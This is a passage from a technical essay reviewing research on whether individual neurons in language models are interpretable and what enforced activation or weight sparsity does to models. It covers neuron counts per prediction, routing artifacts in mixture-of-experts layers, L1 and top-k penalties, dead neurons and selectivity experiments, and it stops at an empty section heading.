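The pseudonymous study *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models (17 dense and six mixtures of experts) with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each word fragment. In all four dense families, the share of neurons kept fell as model size increased. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as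 many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other families, by very different amounts.

| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per word fragment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
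| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Li and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they widened their transformers. The share of active neurons fell, but the count rose. The share matters for skipping unnecessary computation, while the count matters for explaining a prediction, and 286,000 neurons for one word fragment is a lot to explain. The budget may somewhat exaggerate the rise in the count. Larger models usually start from a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase in loss allows them less damage in absolute terms.

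The count doesn't justify the study's title, though, because it measures how many neurons a model uses, not whether a person can understand any one of them. inneratom-ai promises a separate labelling study to test that.

The study also recalculates the figure for the Goodfire model. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router assigns each word fragment to certain experts. The layer may also include a shared expert, a block of neurons that runs on every fragment. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons as kept brings the share to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same budget, which is still sparse but less so than 7.8%.

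Routing can make a neuron look selective whatever its weights are, because a neuron that receives only punctuation will look like a punctuation specialist. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct word fragments, but only on the fragments that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the same fragments were grouped with k-means, a standard method that clusters data points by similarity, instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting.

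This might help explain a result in *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee. They tested how well small sets of neurons could identify a concept, and found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense layers. The gap widened as routing became sparser. They suggest that sparsity pushes neurons towards single meanings, but a router that narrows the range of inputs each neuron receives could produce at least some of the same effect.

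The problem may or may not affect Goodfire's results. inneratom-ai hasn't run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which word fragment is being processed. Even if the problem does affect them, the selectivity is real when the model runs, because the router is part of the network. But it wouldn't be natural sparsity in the strict sense, since the model's designers impose the routing and cap the number of experts that can run.

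### What counts as one job

Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense open model, offers evidence that neurons can be described. A gated neuron's large positive and large negative activations can serve different purposes, so he counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters, but describes the audits as preliminary.

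He acknowledges that these percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting those responses gives the neuron more functions, though related ones. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

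He advises trusting each neuron's natural sparsity and range of activation rather than applying one cut-off to all of them. If one neuron responds to 0.1% of word fragments and another to 10%, inspecting the top 1% of activations would mix the first neuron's real responses with many more fragments that barely affect it, and would show only a tenth of what the second responds to. But choosing a cut-off for each neuron gives the researcher more freedom to find a tidy answer.

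Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This seems to be the most serious criticism of the 90% figure. If a neuron can respond to things as different as "iy" and "do it yourself" and still count as having one meaning, it is hard to know what would count as two, because a sufficiently inventive observer can connect almost any pair of topics through a chain of small steps.

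Observers can also make the opposite mistake, taking a neuron for an arbitrary mixture when the inputs it fires on are related. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into what looks like random characters. The web addresses decoded to "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr", so the observer had plainly missed the connection. Cammarata lists bad tools, bad explanations and bad learning among the causes of apparent polysemanticity, alongside recursive generalisation and superposition.

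Press reports compared the 90% with the roughly 2% of neurons that OpenAI's project could explain in 2023, but those figures come from different models. The Hindustan Times gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the increase. The standards differ, though, because the 2023 figure (1.7% before rounding) counted neurons whose explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in their activations, while the 70% counts neurons that Cammarata judged to have one main meaning. A neuron can easily pass the newer test and fail the older one if its topic is clear but the strength of its response is hard to predict.

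*DUNE* (2026) gives examples of neurons that are hard to capture in a single description. It splits polysemantic neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 270M into narrower subunits. One neuron responded to both web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method divided them into 24, 19 and 24 subunits, respectively. Some subunits responded to much more specific content, such as music releases, cell biology or sports scores.

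The neuron for both mathematics and everyday prose scored 0.93 on an automated test of how well a description fits a neuron, the highest of the three. A high score evidently doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. But these three examples come from a very small model, and Cammarata expects neurons to become narrower as models grow, so they are only weak evidence against his percentages for large models.

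### What a neuron adds to the output

All of these judgements concern the inputs that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, also looked at the neuron's effect. The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. When a neuron fires, it multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by its activation and adds the result to the total. Many different inputs may make the neuron fire, but it can only move the total along one line, forwards or backwards.

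One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the name "John" to the output, both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's role is clear from its output, but someone who looked only at its inputs would see a confusing mixture of cybersecurity and scripture. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John at all.

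Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The test covers only what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, so the result is compatible with a great deal of polysemanticity on the input side. The John neuron passes, for example, although the two situations in which it fires have nothing else in common. But the result does mean that reading a neuron's contribution on a particular occasion would not usually turn up several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, which answers the old concern that each layer has its own code.

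Output vectors can also help in choosing neurons to detect harmful text. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen for what activates them and what they contribute generally did this better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

A stricter test of a description is whether it predicts anything. Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's firings by their connections rather than by whether the texts that activate it look alike, because that similarity depends on what one regards as a single concept. They traced which earlier neurons drive each firing and which later ones use the result, and called each group of firings with similar connections a mode. By this definition, a neuron that fires on two kinds of text has one mode if the rest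 of the network treats both in the same way.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. The rest had only a few important modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings serve a few functions, which is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that every neuron has a single meaning.

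They then had AI agents experiment on the neurons and write descriptions, and tested how well another model could use each description. In one test, that model had to say whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes the test easy, because it is unlikely to have anything to do with, for example, a neuron for Colorado. A passage about Utah would better test whether the description correctly identifies what makes that neuron fire.

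Accuracy against random text can also overstate performance in use. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 16% of the passages it flagged would activate the neuron.

Simulation is a harder test, and probably the most informative. The judge predicted the neuron's activation for each word fragment, using only the description. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the researchers measured how much of this damage the simulated activations repaired. When the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable. This shows that the descriptions capture much of what the rest of the network depends on. But over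 a quarter of the repairable damage remained, and nobody knows how such errors would combine across thousands of neurons.

The judge could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments. This makes it less likely that a description merely summarises the examples the agent saw, though it tests only very strong firing. Across their tests, Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on that firing and the more precisely a description fits it.

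### From neurons to an explanation of the whole model

Circuits are the first step from single neurons to whole behaviours. inneratom-ai credits Transluce, a research organisation, with showing in November 2025 that a circuit made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful, meaning that it has few parts that together reproduce what the full model does. Researchers had long assumed that such a circuit would be far too large to study. On a test of subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between forms such as "is" and "are", about 100 neurons were enough, and the circuits were as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. The same line of work found groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of a chain of reasoning, such as working out which state a city is in before naming that state's capital.

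The circuit of a hundred neurons is much smaller than the set of 286,000 that the largest Gemma model needed because it only has to preserve one choice in one type of sentence. The larger set has to preserve the model's entire prediction of the next word fragment, on average, across ordinary text. A model can have thousands of small, understandable circuits and still need a very large number of neurons to do everything it does.

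*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups without specifying their functions in advance. It calls a group necessary if switching it off substantially changes the model's prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays largely the same when every other MLP neuron in the same layers is switched off. In one example, six neurons and four more that are always on could replace all the MLP computation in six layers. The median change in the prediction, measured by KL divergence, was 0.053, which is roughly the value for changing a 50–50 forecast to about 66–34.

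This test is more demanding than most because it keeps a few neurons and removes the rest, but it leaves attention and the other layers intact. Many prompts also remained unexplained. Some may require many neurons at once, while for others the search method may have missed a small group that would be enough. The results don't distinguish between these cases, so the share of behaviour that small groups of neurons can explain is still unknown.

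Factual recall seems to fall between the two. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the fact is not stored in a single place. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Recall can therefore be explained in terms of neurons, although the explanation is long.

Cammarata is optimistic about reaching a complete explanation because he thinks understanding accumulates. As in a jigsaw puzzle, each neuron researchers identify limits what its neighbours could be doing. In the passages thezvi quotes, he suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about, such as deception. He adds, as a highly speculative idea, that this might be most of what interpretability needs. His hope is reasonable, but it depends on the early identifications being right, because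 a loose description of one neuron does little to narrow down what its neighbours could be doing, and a wrong description misleads researchers about them.

According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda thinks it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could turn out to be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is silly, but describing neurons one at a time doesn't reveal what a rare pairing of them does, and there are far too many pairings to check. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful response to the essay, also allows that Cammarata may be right about his discovery but wrong about what it means.

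The choice of test data makes this gap harder to see. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that an original purpose of the field was to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Yet most of the evidence for readable neurons is averaged over ordinary text, which contains few such situations. A 2.9% rise in average loss could come from slightly worse predictions throughout the text, or from a loss almost four times as high on 1 word fragment in 100 with no change on the other 99.

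## What happens when sparse activity is demanded during training?

Even if a person could describe most of the neurons in a large model, a single prediction might still depend on hundreds of thousands of them. Requiring fewer active neurons during training should reduce that number. It could also reduce the computation needed to run the model, because a neuron with an activation of zero can't affect the output, so the computer can skip it. Achieving one of these goals doesn't always achieve the other, and so far enforced sparsity has done more to reduce computation than to make models easier to understand.

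### A price or a quota

An L1 penalty adds the absolute sizes of the activations to the loss, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Its effect is easiest to see on one activation. Suppose the activation would be x without the penalty, and that moving it to another value a raises the ordinary loss by ½(a − x)². Training then minimises

½(a − x)² + λ|a|

For positive a, the slope of this expression is a − x + λ, which is zero when a = x − λ. That solution is positive only if x is larger than λ. The same argument for negative a gives a = x + λ, which works only if x is below −λ. If x lies between −λ and λ, the expression rises in both directions away from zero, so the minimum is at a = 0. One formula covers all three cases:

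a = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ, 0)

With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.3, an activation of 0.2 becomes 0 and one of 1.0 becomes 0.7. The penalty removes weak activations, as intended, but it also subtracts 0.3 from every activation that survives. An L0 penalty of the same strength would remove the 0.2 and leave the 1.0 unchanged, because keeping an activation adds 0.3 to the loss whatever its size, while removing the 1.0 adds ½ × 1.0² = 0.5. A penalty on squared activations would produce no zeros, because its gradient shrinks as an activation approaches zero.

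A real network can partly offset the shrinkage by rescaling its weights. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias halve and its outgoing weights double, its activation halves but its effect on the next layer stays the same. This lowers the L1 penalty without making any neuron inactive. Weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, limits this rescaling by discouraging large outgoing weights. The same λ can therefore have quite different effects in training recipes with different amounts of weight decay.

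A network can't get around a top-k rule by rescaling its activations, because rescaling doesn't change how many survive. But L1 penalizes activity without fixing the number of active neurons, so the network can use many on a difficult input and few on an easy one. A strict top-k rule requires the same number for every input, which over-specifies the solution in the same way as the earlier example of exactly 2 neurons in 10.

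### How neurons die

Both methods can leave neurons permanently inactive. A ReLU neuron gets no gradient from inputs that leave it off, which is harmless if other inputs activate it. But if the penalty pushes its pre-activation below zero on every input, the neuron gets no gradient from any of them, or from the penalty, because its activation is always zero. It can then recover only if changes in earlier layers happen to push its pre-activation above zero again.

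Top-k can do the same to a neuron that never ranks among the k largest. Even if its pre-activation is positive, the rule removes it from the output, so the loss doesn't depend on it.

Dead neurons aren't necessarily harmful. A network with more neurons than it needs can lose some without getting worse, and a neuron that fires on one input in a million may look dead in a small sample. The harm depends on what the dead neurons would have learned, which is hard to measure. One way to test for it is to revive them and see whether the network improves.

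### Cheaper language models

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that language models can tolerate a strong demand for sparsity. The team, from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, trained models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters from scratch, using ReLU in the gates and penalising the average absolute activation across neurons, tokens and layers. They also had to write new GPU software, because GPUs handle dense arithmetic so efficiently that standard sparse routines often run slower despite doing fewer calculations.

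They tried eight penalty strengths on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons in each MLP block, and recommended a coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The table compares the model trained with that coefficient to unpenalised models and to two attempts to prevent dead neurons. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, and speed is relative to the ReLU model without a penalty.

| Version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Active neurons per layer | Accuracy | Loss | Speed when run |
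|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 47.1% | 2.240 | −0.5% |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 | baseline |
| ReLU, recommended penalty | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 | +17.9% |
| The same, with dead neurons revived | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 | +19.1% |
| ReLU, much stronger penalty introduced late | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 | +1.9% |

The unpenalised ReLU model was already sparse, with 16% of its neurons active. The penalty reduced this to 0.5% and barely changed accuracy. The loss, which is probably the more sensitive measure, rose by 0.042, nearly three times the difference between ReLU and SiLU. The recommended version is 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the SiLU model, which is closer to current practice. This is a small drop in accuracy for cutting the number of active neurons per layer from 5,632 to 29.

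The coefficient can't go far above the recommended setting before accuracy drops. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the speed gain rose to 25.5%, but accuracy fell to 44.8%. At 10⁻⁴, fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average.

The speed gain grew with model size, from 17.0% in the smallest model to 20.5% in the largest. With the penalty, the smallest model trained 1.5% slower, while the largest trained 21.9% faster, partly because the memory savings let it process larger batches. The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest, but the larger models had more layers of the same width, so the total per word fragment rose from about 310 to about 910. inneratom-ai found the same pattern in ordinary models.

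With the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 800 neurons per word fragment, instead of the 25,500 or so it would have used without it. Anyone trying to explain a prediction therefore has far fewer neurons to examine, but measurements of accuracy and speed don't show whether the remaining 800 are any easier to understand.

The penalty on activity also let the number of active neurons vary between word fragments. In most layers, some fragments activated more than ten times as many neurons as the average fragment. Pieces of web links and of contractions such as "doesn't" activated the fewest, and what follows them is usually easy to predict. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first few fragments of a text, where the model has little context.

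### Reviving dead neurons

In Cetin and colleagues' models, over 30% of neurons were dead at the recommended penalty, and stronger penalties killed more. The researchers counted a neuron as dead if it never fired during a whole training step, which covered about a million word fragments. Most died within roughly the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps.

Mixing a little random noise into the gate weights of every dead neuron after each step nearly eliminated dead neurons, and accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%. But the loss didn't improve, so the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. The dead neurons seem to have been mostly surplus, so the penalty must have hurt performance in some other way. This could change with longer training, since these models were trained on only about 20 word fragments per parameter, and a model that learns more may need the spare capacity.

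The late penalty is more relevant to crowding out. The researchers trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty, then raised its coefficient over another 5,000 steps to 15 times the recommended value. Very few neurons died, and the model ended with 108 active neurons per layer instead of 29, despite the much stronger penalty. Its sparsity decreased as training went on. This suggests that the early steps strongly affect which solution the network reaches, as Hoefler and colleagues' survey found for connections. The denser model's loss was only 0.004 lower, though, and its accuracy was slightly lower. If the early penalty did block a different organisation, that organisation doesn't seem to have been much better for predicting text.

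### A quota in a larger training run

In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) used top-k to restore the sparsity that language models lost when they moved away from ReLU. They retrained Google's Gemma-2 2B with its original data and procedure, but allowed only about 8% of the 13,824 neurons in each MLP block to be active and limited each word fragment to attending to 256 others. The new model roughly matched the original on standard benchmarks while using 40% of the arithmetic. It generated text up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and 1.40 times as fast on a low-end GPU.

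Finding the k largest of thousands of values is slow, and a standard routine made training more than ten times slower. Chong You and colleagues instead assume that the values follow a bell curve and calculate a cutoff from their mean and standard deviation. Keeping the largest 8% requires a cutoff about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. They subtract the cutoff from every value and set negative results to zero. With a cutoff of 1.4, for example, a value of 1.5 becomes 0.1 and a value of 3 becomes 1.6.

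This is the L1 shrinkage formula for positive values, with the cutoff in place of λ. Unlike ordinary top-k, it shrinks the values it keeps. You et al. accept the shrinkage because it makes the output change gradually as a value crosses the cutoff, which suits gradient descent. The quota is also approximate, because the number of values kept depends on how closely the full set follows a bell curve.

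The model saves further computation by using part of each neuron's input to decide whether the neuron should be active, and processing the rest only for the neurons it selects. This selection step also improves quality. In shorter training runs, adding plain top-k to Gemma's usual design at the same 8% made the loss noticeably worse. You et al. say the selection step is the only difference between that version and their own MLP block, and they seem surprised that it helps. The changes to attention improved quality too. The near-equal benchmark scores therefore show that the redesign as a whole lowers quality very little, but the 8% limit alone probably lowers it more.

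### Collapse in a small image model

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that interpretability collapses under extreme sparsity, whatever method produces it. Their experiments used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (here ten) and rebuilds the image from them. They attached sparse autoencoders to this network, and the larger one had a dictionary of 8,192 entries. The units that died were entries in this dictionary, not neurons in the image model, though the last stage of training adjusted the dictionary and the image model together.

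The images were synthetic. dSprites contains black-and-white shapes that vary in five ways, such as size and position. Shapes3D contains coloured scenes that vary in six ways, such as wall colour and object shape. After initial training, Roy and colleagues either reduced the number of active entries from 500 to 50 with top-k or gradually raised an L1 penalty a hundredfold.

An entry counted as dead if it was active on fewer than 1 in 1,000 images. The mutual information gap measures disentanglement, and is high when each property of the image, such as wall colour, is represented mainly by one number instead of several. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation of the gap.

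| Images | Method | Dead entries | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Top-k | 34.4% | 0.142 ± 0.038 |
| dSprites | L1 | 41.7% | 0.226 ± 0.248 |
| Shapes3D | Top-k | 62.7% | 0.183 ± 0.094 |
| Shapes3D | L1 | 90.6% | 0.167 ± 0.072 |

With 500 active entries, only 1.2% had been dead on dSprites and 4.8% on Shapes3D. On Shapes3D, the number of specialised entries, those that carried a lot of information about one property, fell from 905 to 328 with top-k and ended at 86 with L1. The change on dSprites is unclear because the study gives 1,188 as both the count before the limit tightened and the count afterwards.

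Roy and colleagues find it paradoxical that the disentanglement score stayed stable while so many entries died. This seems less puzzling because they computed the score on the image model's ten numbers, whereas most of the deaths were in a separate dictionary. The score was also noisy, with a standard deviation larger than its average in one case, so three runs could easily have missed a real change. Still, the result supports the warning that a dictionary can be largely unused even when the overall score is good.

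The high death rates don't prove that useful features disappeared. A dictionary of 8,192 entries may be far larger than images with five or six varying properties require, and the reconstruction error stayed stable as entries died. The loss of specialised entries on Shapes3D is better evidence of harm, but several entries can specialise in the same property, so the count of specialised entries may include duplicates.

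The agreement between L1 and top-k is also weaker evidence of a fundamental limit than it seems. Roy and colleagues treat the methods as very different because top-k blocks gradients to the entries it rejects, while L1 supposedly preserves them. But their dictionary entries use ReLU, which blocks the gradient to any inactive entry under either method. They report at least 99.5% sparsity for L1 and 90% for top-k, but the 90% seems to be the reduction from 500 active entries to 50. With 50 active entries, 99.4% of the dictionary is inactive, so the two methods may have been about equally strict.

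Training with top-k for another 100 passes through the data brought little recovery. On dSprites, the share of dead entries went from 34.4% to 34.7%, and the number of specialised entries fell by 54%. On Shapes3D, the share of dead entries fell from 62.7% to 59.8%, and the number of specialised entries rose by 82%. Extra training under the limit of 50 therefore didn't undo most of the damage, but the experiment didn't test whether lifting the limit would have.

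Training included two ways of reviving entries, but one reset inactive entries only when more than half the dictionary was dead, so it would not have operated on dSprites, where about a third was dead. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that improving the revival method changed their death rates from those in an earlier version. Cetin and colleagues revived nearly all their dead neurons by intervening after every step, though in a very different kind of network.

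The study is therefore good evidence that careless sparsification can leave most of a dictionary unused. But it tested only one architecture, with 69 million parameters, on two sets of synthetic images, so it can't show that this holds for neural networks in general. Roy and colleagues expect worse results on real data because results were worse on Shapes3D than on dSprites, but two datasets are too few to establish a trend.

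### Softmax linear units

*Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, used sparsity specifically to make neurons easier to interpret. It replaced the usual activation function in transformers with one in which neurons suppress one another. The new function multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax value, a share of 1 proportional to the pre-activation's exponential. Inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. An input of 4 among zeros stays close to 4, but four inputs of 1 all shrink to ¼. The function therefore favours concepts with their own neuron over those spread across many neurons, without a sparsity penalty or a fixed number k of active neurons.

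On its own, this function made neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after the function. They then took 60 neurons from each of five models and 60 from each ordinary counterpart, and examined each neuron for a minute or two without knowing which kind of model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

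In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two, so the competition wasn't responsible for the whole improvement.

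The normalisation step may also have undone some of the effect of the competition. When a concept is spread over many neurons, the activation function makes the whole pattern small, and normalisation scales it back up. Concepts could therefore remain in superposition as faint patterns that a researcher looking at the activations before normalisation would miss. One of the researchers checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that after normalisation its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but the result fits the recovery in performance.

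Elhage and colleagues still considered the new function an improvement, because it let them understand neurons they had made no progress on before, especially in the first layer. They later became more pessimistic about their test. It covered only strong firings, and further experiments suggested that a neuron can have a single meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, particularly if researchers design the model to do well on such tests. Cammarata's percentages similarly depend on how weak an activation he counts.

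### Why a sparse architecture doesn't guarantee single meanings

By the following year, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had given up on this approach because neurons remained polysemantic even in their models with only one active neuron at a time. They had expected to be able to build a model without superposition, which would probably have performed badly but would still have been useful to study as a clean example.

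Cross-entropy caused the polysemanticity in their example with four situations and one neuron, because it gave a lower loss when the neuron covered two situations instead of one. Other losses don't necessarily have this effect. If the same model trains on squared error, a neuron that fires only on A gives a loss of 0 on A and ⅔ on each of the other situations, for an average of ½. A neuron that fires on both A and B gives ½ in every situation, so the average is the same and training favours neither. For some tasks, squared error is lower for a neuron with one meaning. Language models train on cross-entropy, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make them fully monosemantic.

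The argument is convincing for a network with too few neurons. If only one neuron can be active at a time, the layer can distinguish at most one situation per neuron, plus the case where none fires. Language contains far more situations than that, so some neurons must cover several. But we can infer little from the argument about which situations they will combine. In the example, all four situations call for different words, so any pairing is equally good. In real text, combining situations that call for similar words would harm predictions less, so the result might be closer to Cammarata's coarse but related groups than to an arbitrary mixture.

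Cammarata's later results are also a reason not to give up on architecture altogether. He made an image classifier's last layer readable by changing the architecture, without enforcing sparsity. His standard for saying that a neuron has a single meaning is looser than Bricken and colleagues', so his results don't contradict theirs. They suggest that architecture can make neurons much more readable, even if it can't make all of them monosemantic, and that limiting activity may not be the best way to make neurons readable.

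### Competition as a training aid

Researchers can also enforce sparsity only during training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of about 3 million parameters on simple children's stories. The model processes each input twice, once as an ordinary transformer and once with learned gates that keep only the k highest-scoring units and switch off the rest. The training loss is the sum of the losses from both versions. They removed the gates after training.

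This design should keep neurons from dying. Every neuron can still learn through the unrestricted version, and the gates use a smooth approximation of top-k when calculating gradients, so units outside the top k can still be selected later.

The neurons became more specialised on several measures. The circuit that identifies the recipient in sentences such as "John gave a drink to Mary" had 79 connections in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the eight self-ablating ones. In one self-ablating model, an automated test scored how accurately written explanations of each neuron predicted its activity, and the average was 0.46, compared with 0.41 in the ordinary model. Neurons in that model's later layers also responded to fewer types of word.

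However, the models being compared don't perform equally well. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word fragment, rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97 (13–22%). Ferrao and colleagues call this modest, but a model that has learned less may also have smaller circuits. A stricter limit didn't consistently shrink the circuit. In the version where each layer makes its own choices, the circuit had 36 connections with k = 8, 30 with k = 4, 54 with k = 2 and 36 with k = 1.

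The paper also reports that overall sparsity fell, which would mean that neurons became more specialised while the network as a whole became more active. The evidence is an L1 measure that rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76, but the paper describes it as a measure of activations in one place and of weights in another. In either case, a higher L1 can mean larger values instead of more nonzero ones. The result does show that a constraint on activity needn't reduce every measure of activity once the constraint is gone, and that specialisation and sparsity need separate tests.

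### Training for and against selectivity

If specialised neurons help a network, encouraging them should improve performance, or at least not hurt it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in convolutional image classifiers in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which is the difference between its average activation for the class that activates it most and its average activation for all other classes, divided by the sum of those two averages. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

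They then added the average selectivity score to the training objective, with a coefficient that could reward or punish selectivity. They ran each setting 20 times. In ResNet18, trained on small photographs from 200 classes, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Punishing selectivity until it reached 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was back to about its original level, and it fell further at lower selectivity. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and the strongest setting reduced it to about 25%.

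Two other networks did not improve with lower selectivity, but they could lose much of it with little loss of accuracy. ResNet20 kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and lost only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks.

A network could have avoided the penalty by spreading each class-specific signal over several units, so that no single unit looked selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. Even this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the network had become less selective, except perhaps in its last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. They also ruled out sparsity as the reason extra selectivity was harmful, because most units were still active on at least 80% of images after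 accuracy had clearly suffered.

For ResNet18, the structure that emerged from ordinary training wasn't the best available, and a constraint that opposed it improved the result. The experiments are also evidence against assuming that more specialisation is better. Ferrao and colleagues later found similar evidence in language models, where the more specialised models predicted text less well, though these models differed in much more than selectivity.

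But Leavitt and Morcos measured how selective neurons are for the classes in the dataset, which isn't the same as whether each neuron has one meaning. Cammarata's V-shape neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars, so it would score lower than a neuron that responds only to cats, even if it detects only V shapes. A network with low class selectivity could still consist of readable neurons that detect shapes, textures and other features that many classes share.

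## What is gained and lost by training with almost no connections?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs to trace. Limiting how many neurons fire, by contrast, doesn't limit how many others each one depends on. In a dense layer, a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand may still receive signals from thousands of sources, all of which may help explain why it fired.

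The models are small, most with eight layers, and are trained only on Python code that larger language models wrote for the purpose. Some of that code is especially simple and repetitive, to make it easier to find tidy mechanisms in a small network.

### The training rule

After each update from AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction they keep falls steadily from all the weights to as few as 1 in 1,000 over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, and then stays fixed. They restrict activations less, keeping the largest quarter at many points in the network.

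A deleted connection can come back. Its weight is zero but still has a gradient, so the next update may make it larger than one of the weights that were kept. If it doesn't, the rule sets the weight back to zero. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't explore the possible sets of connections very efficiently. Starting with a dense network helps substantially, though some schedules that tightened the limit on connections within the first few steps reached a similar final loss.

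Parts of this rule over-specify the solution. Every matrix must have the same fraction of nonzero weights, although nothing about Python suggests that attention and MLP blocks need equal shares. The rule also leaves each neuron with at least four nonzero weights, to reduce dead neurons. This minimum made the loss worse and had an unclear effect on interpretability. The researchers aren't sure they would use it again.

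### How the circuit score works

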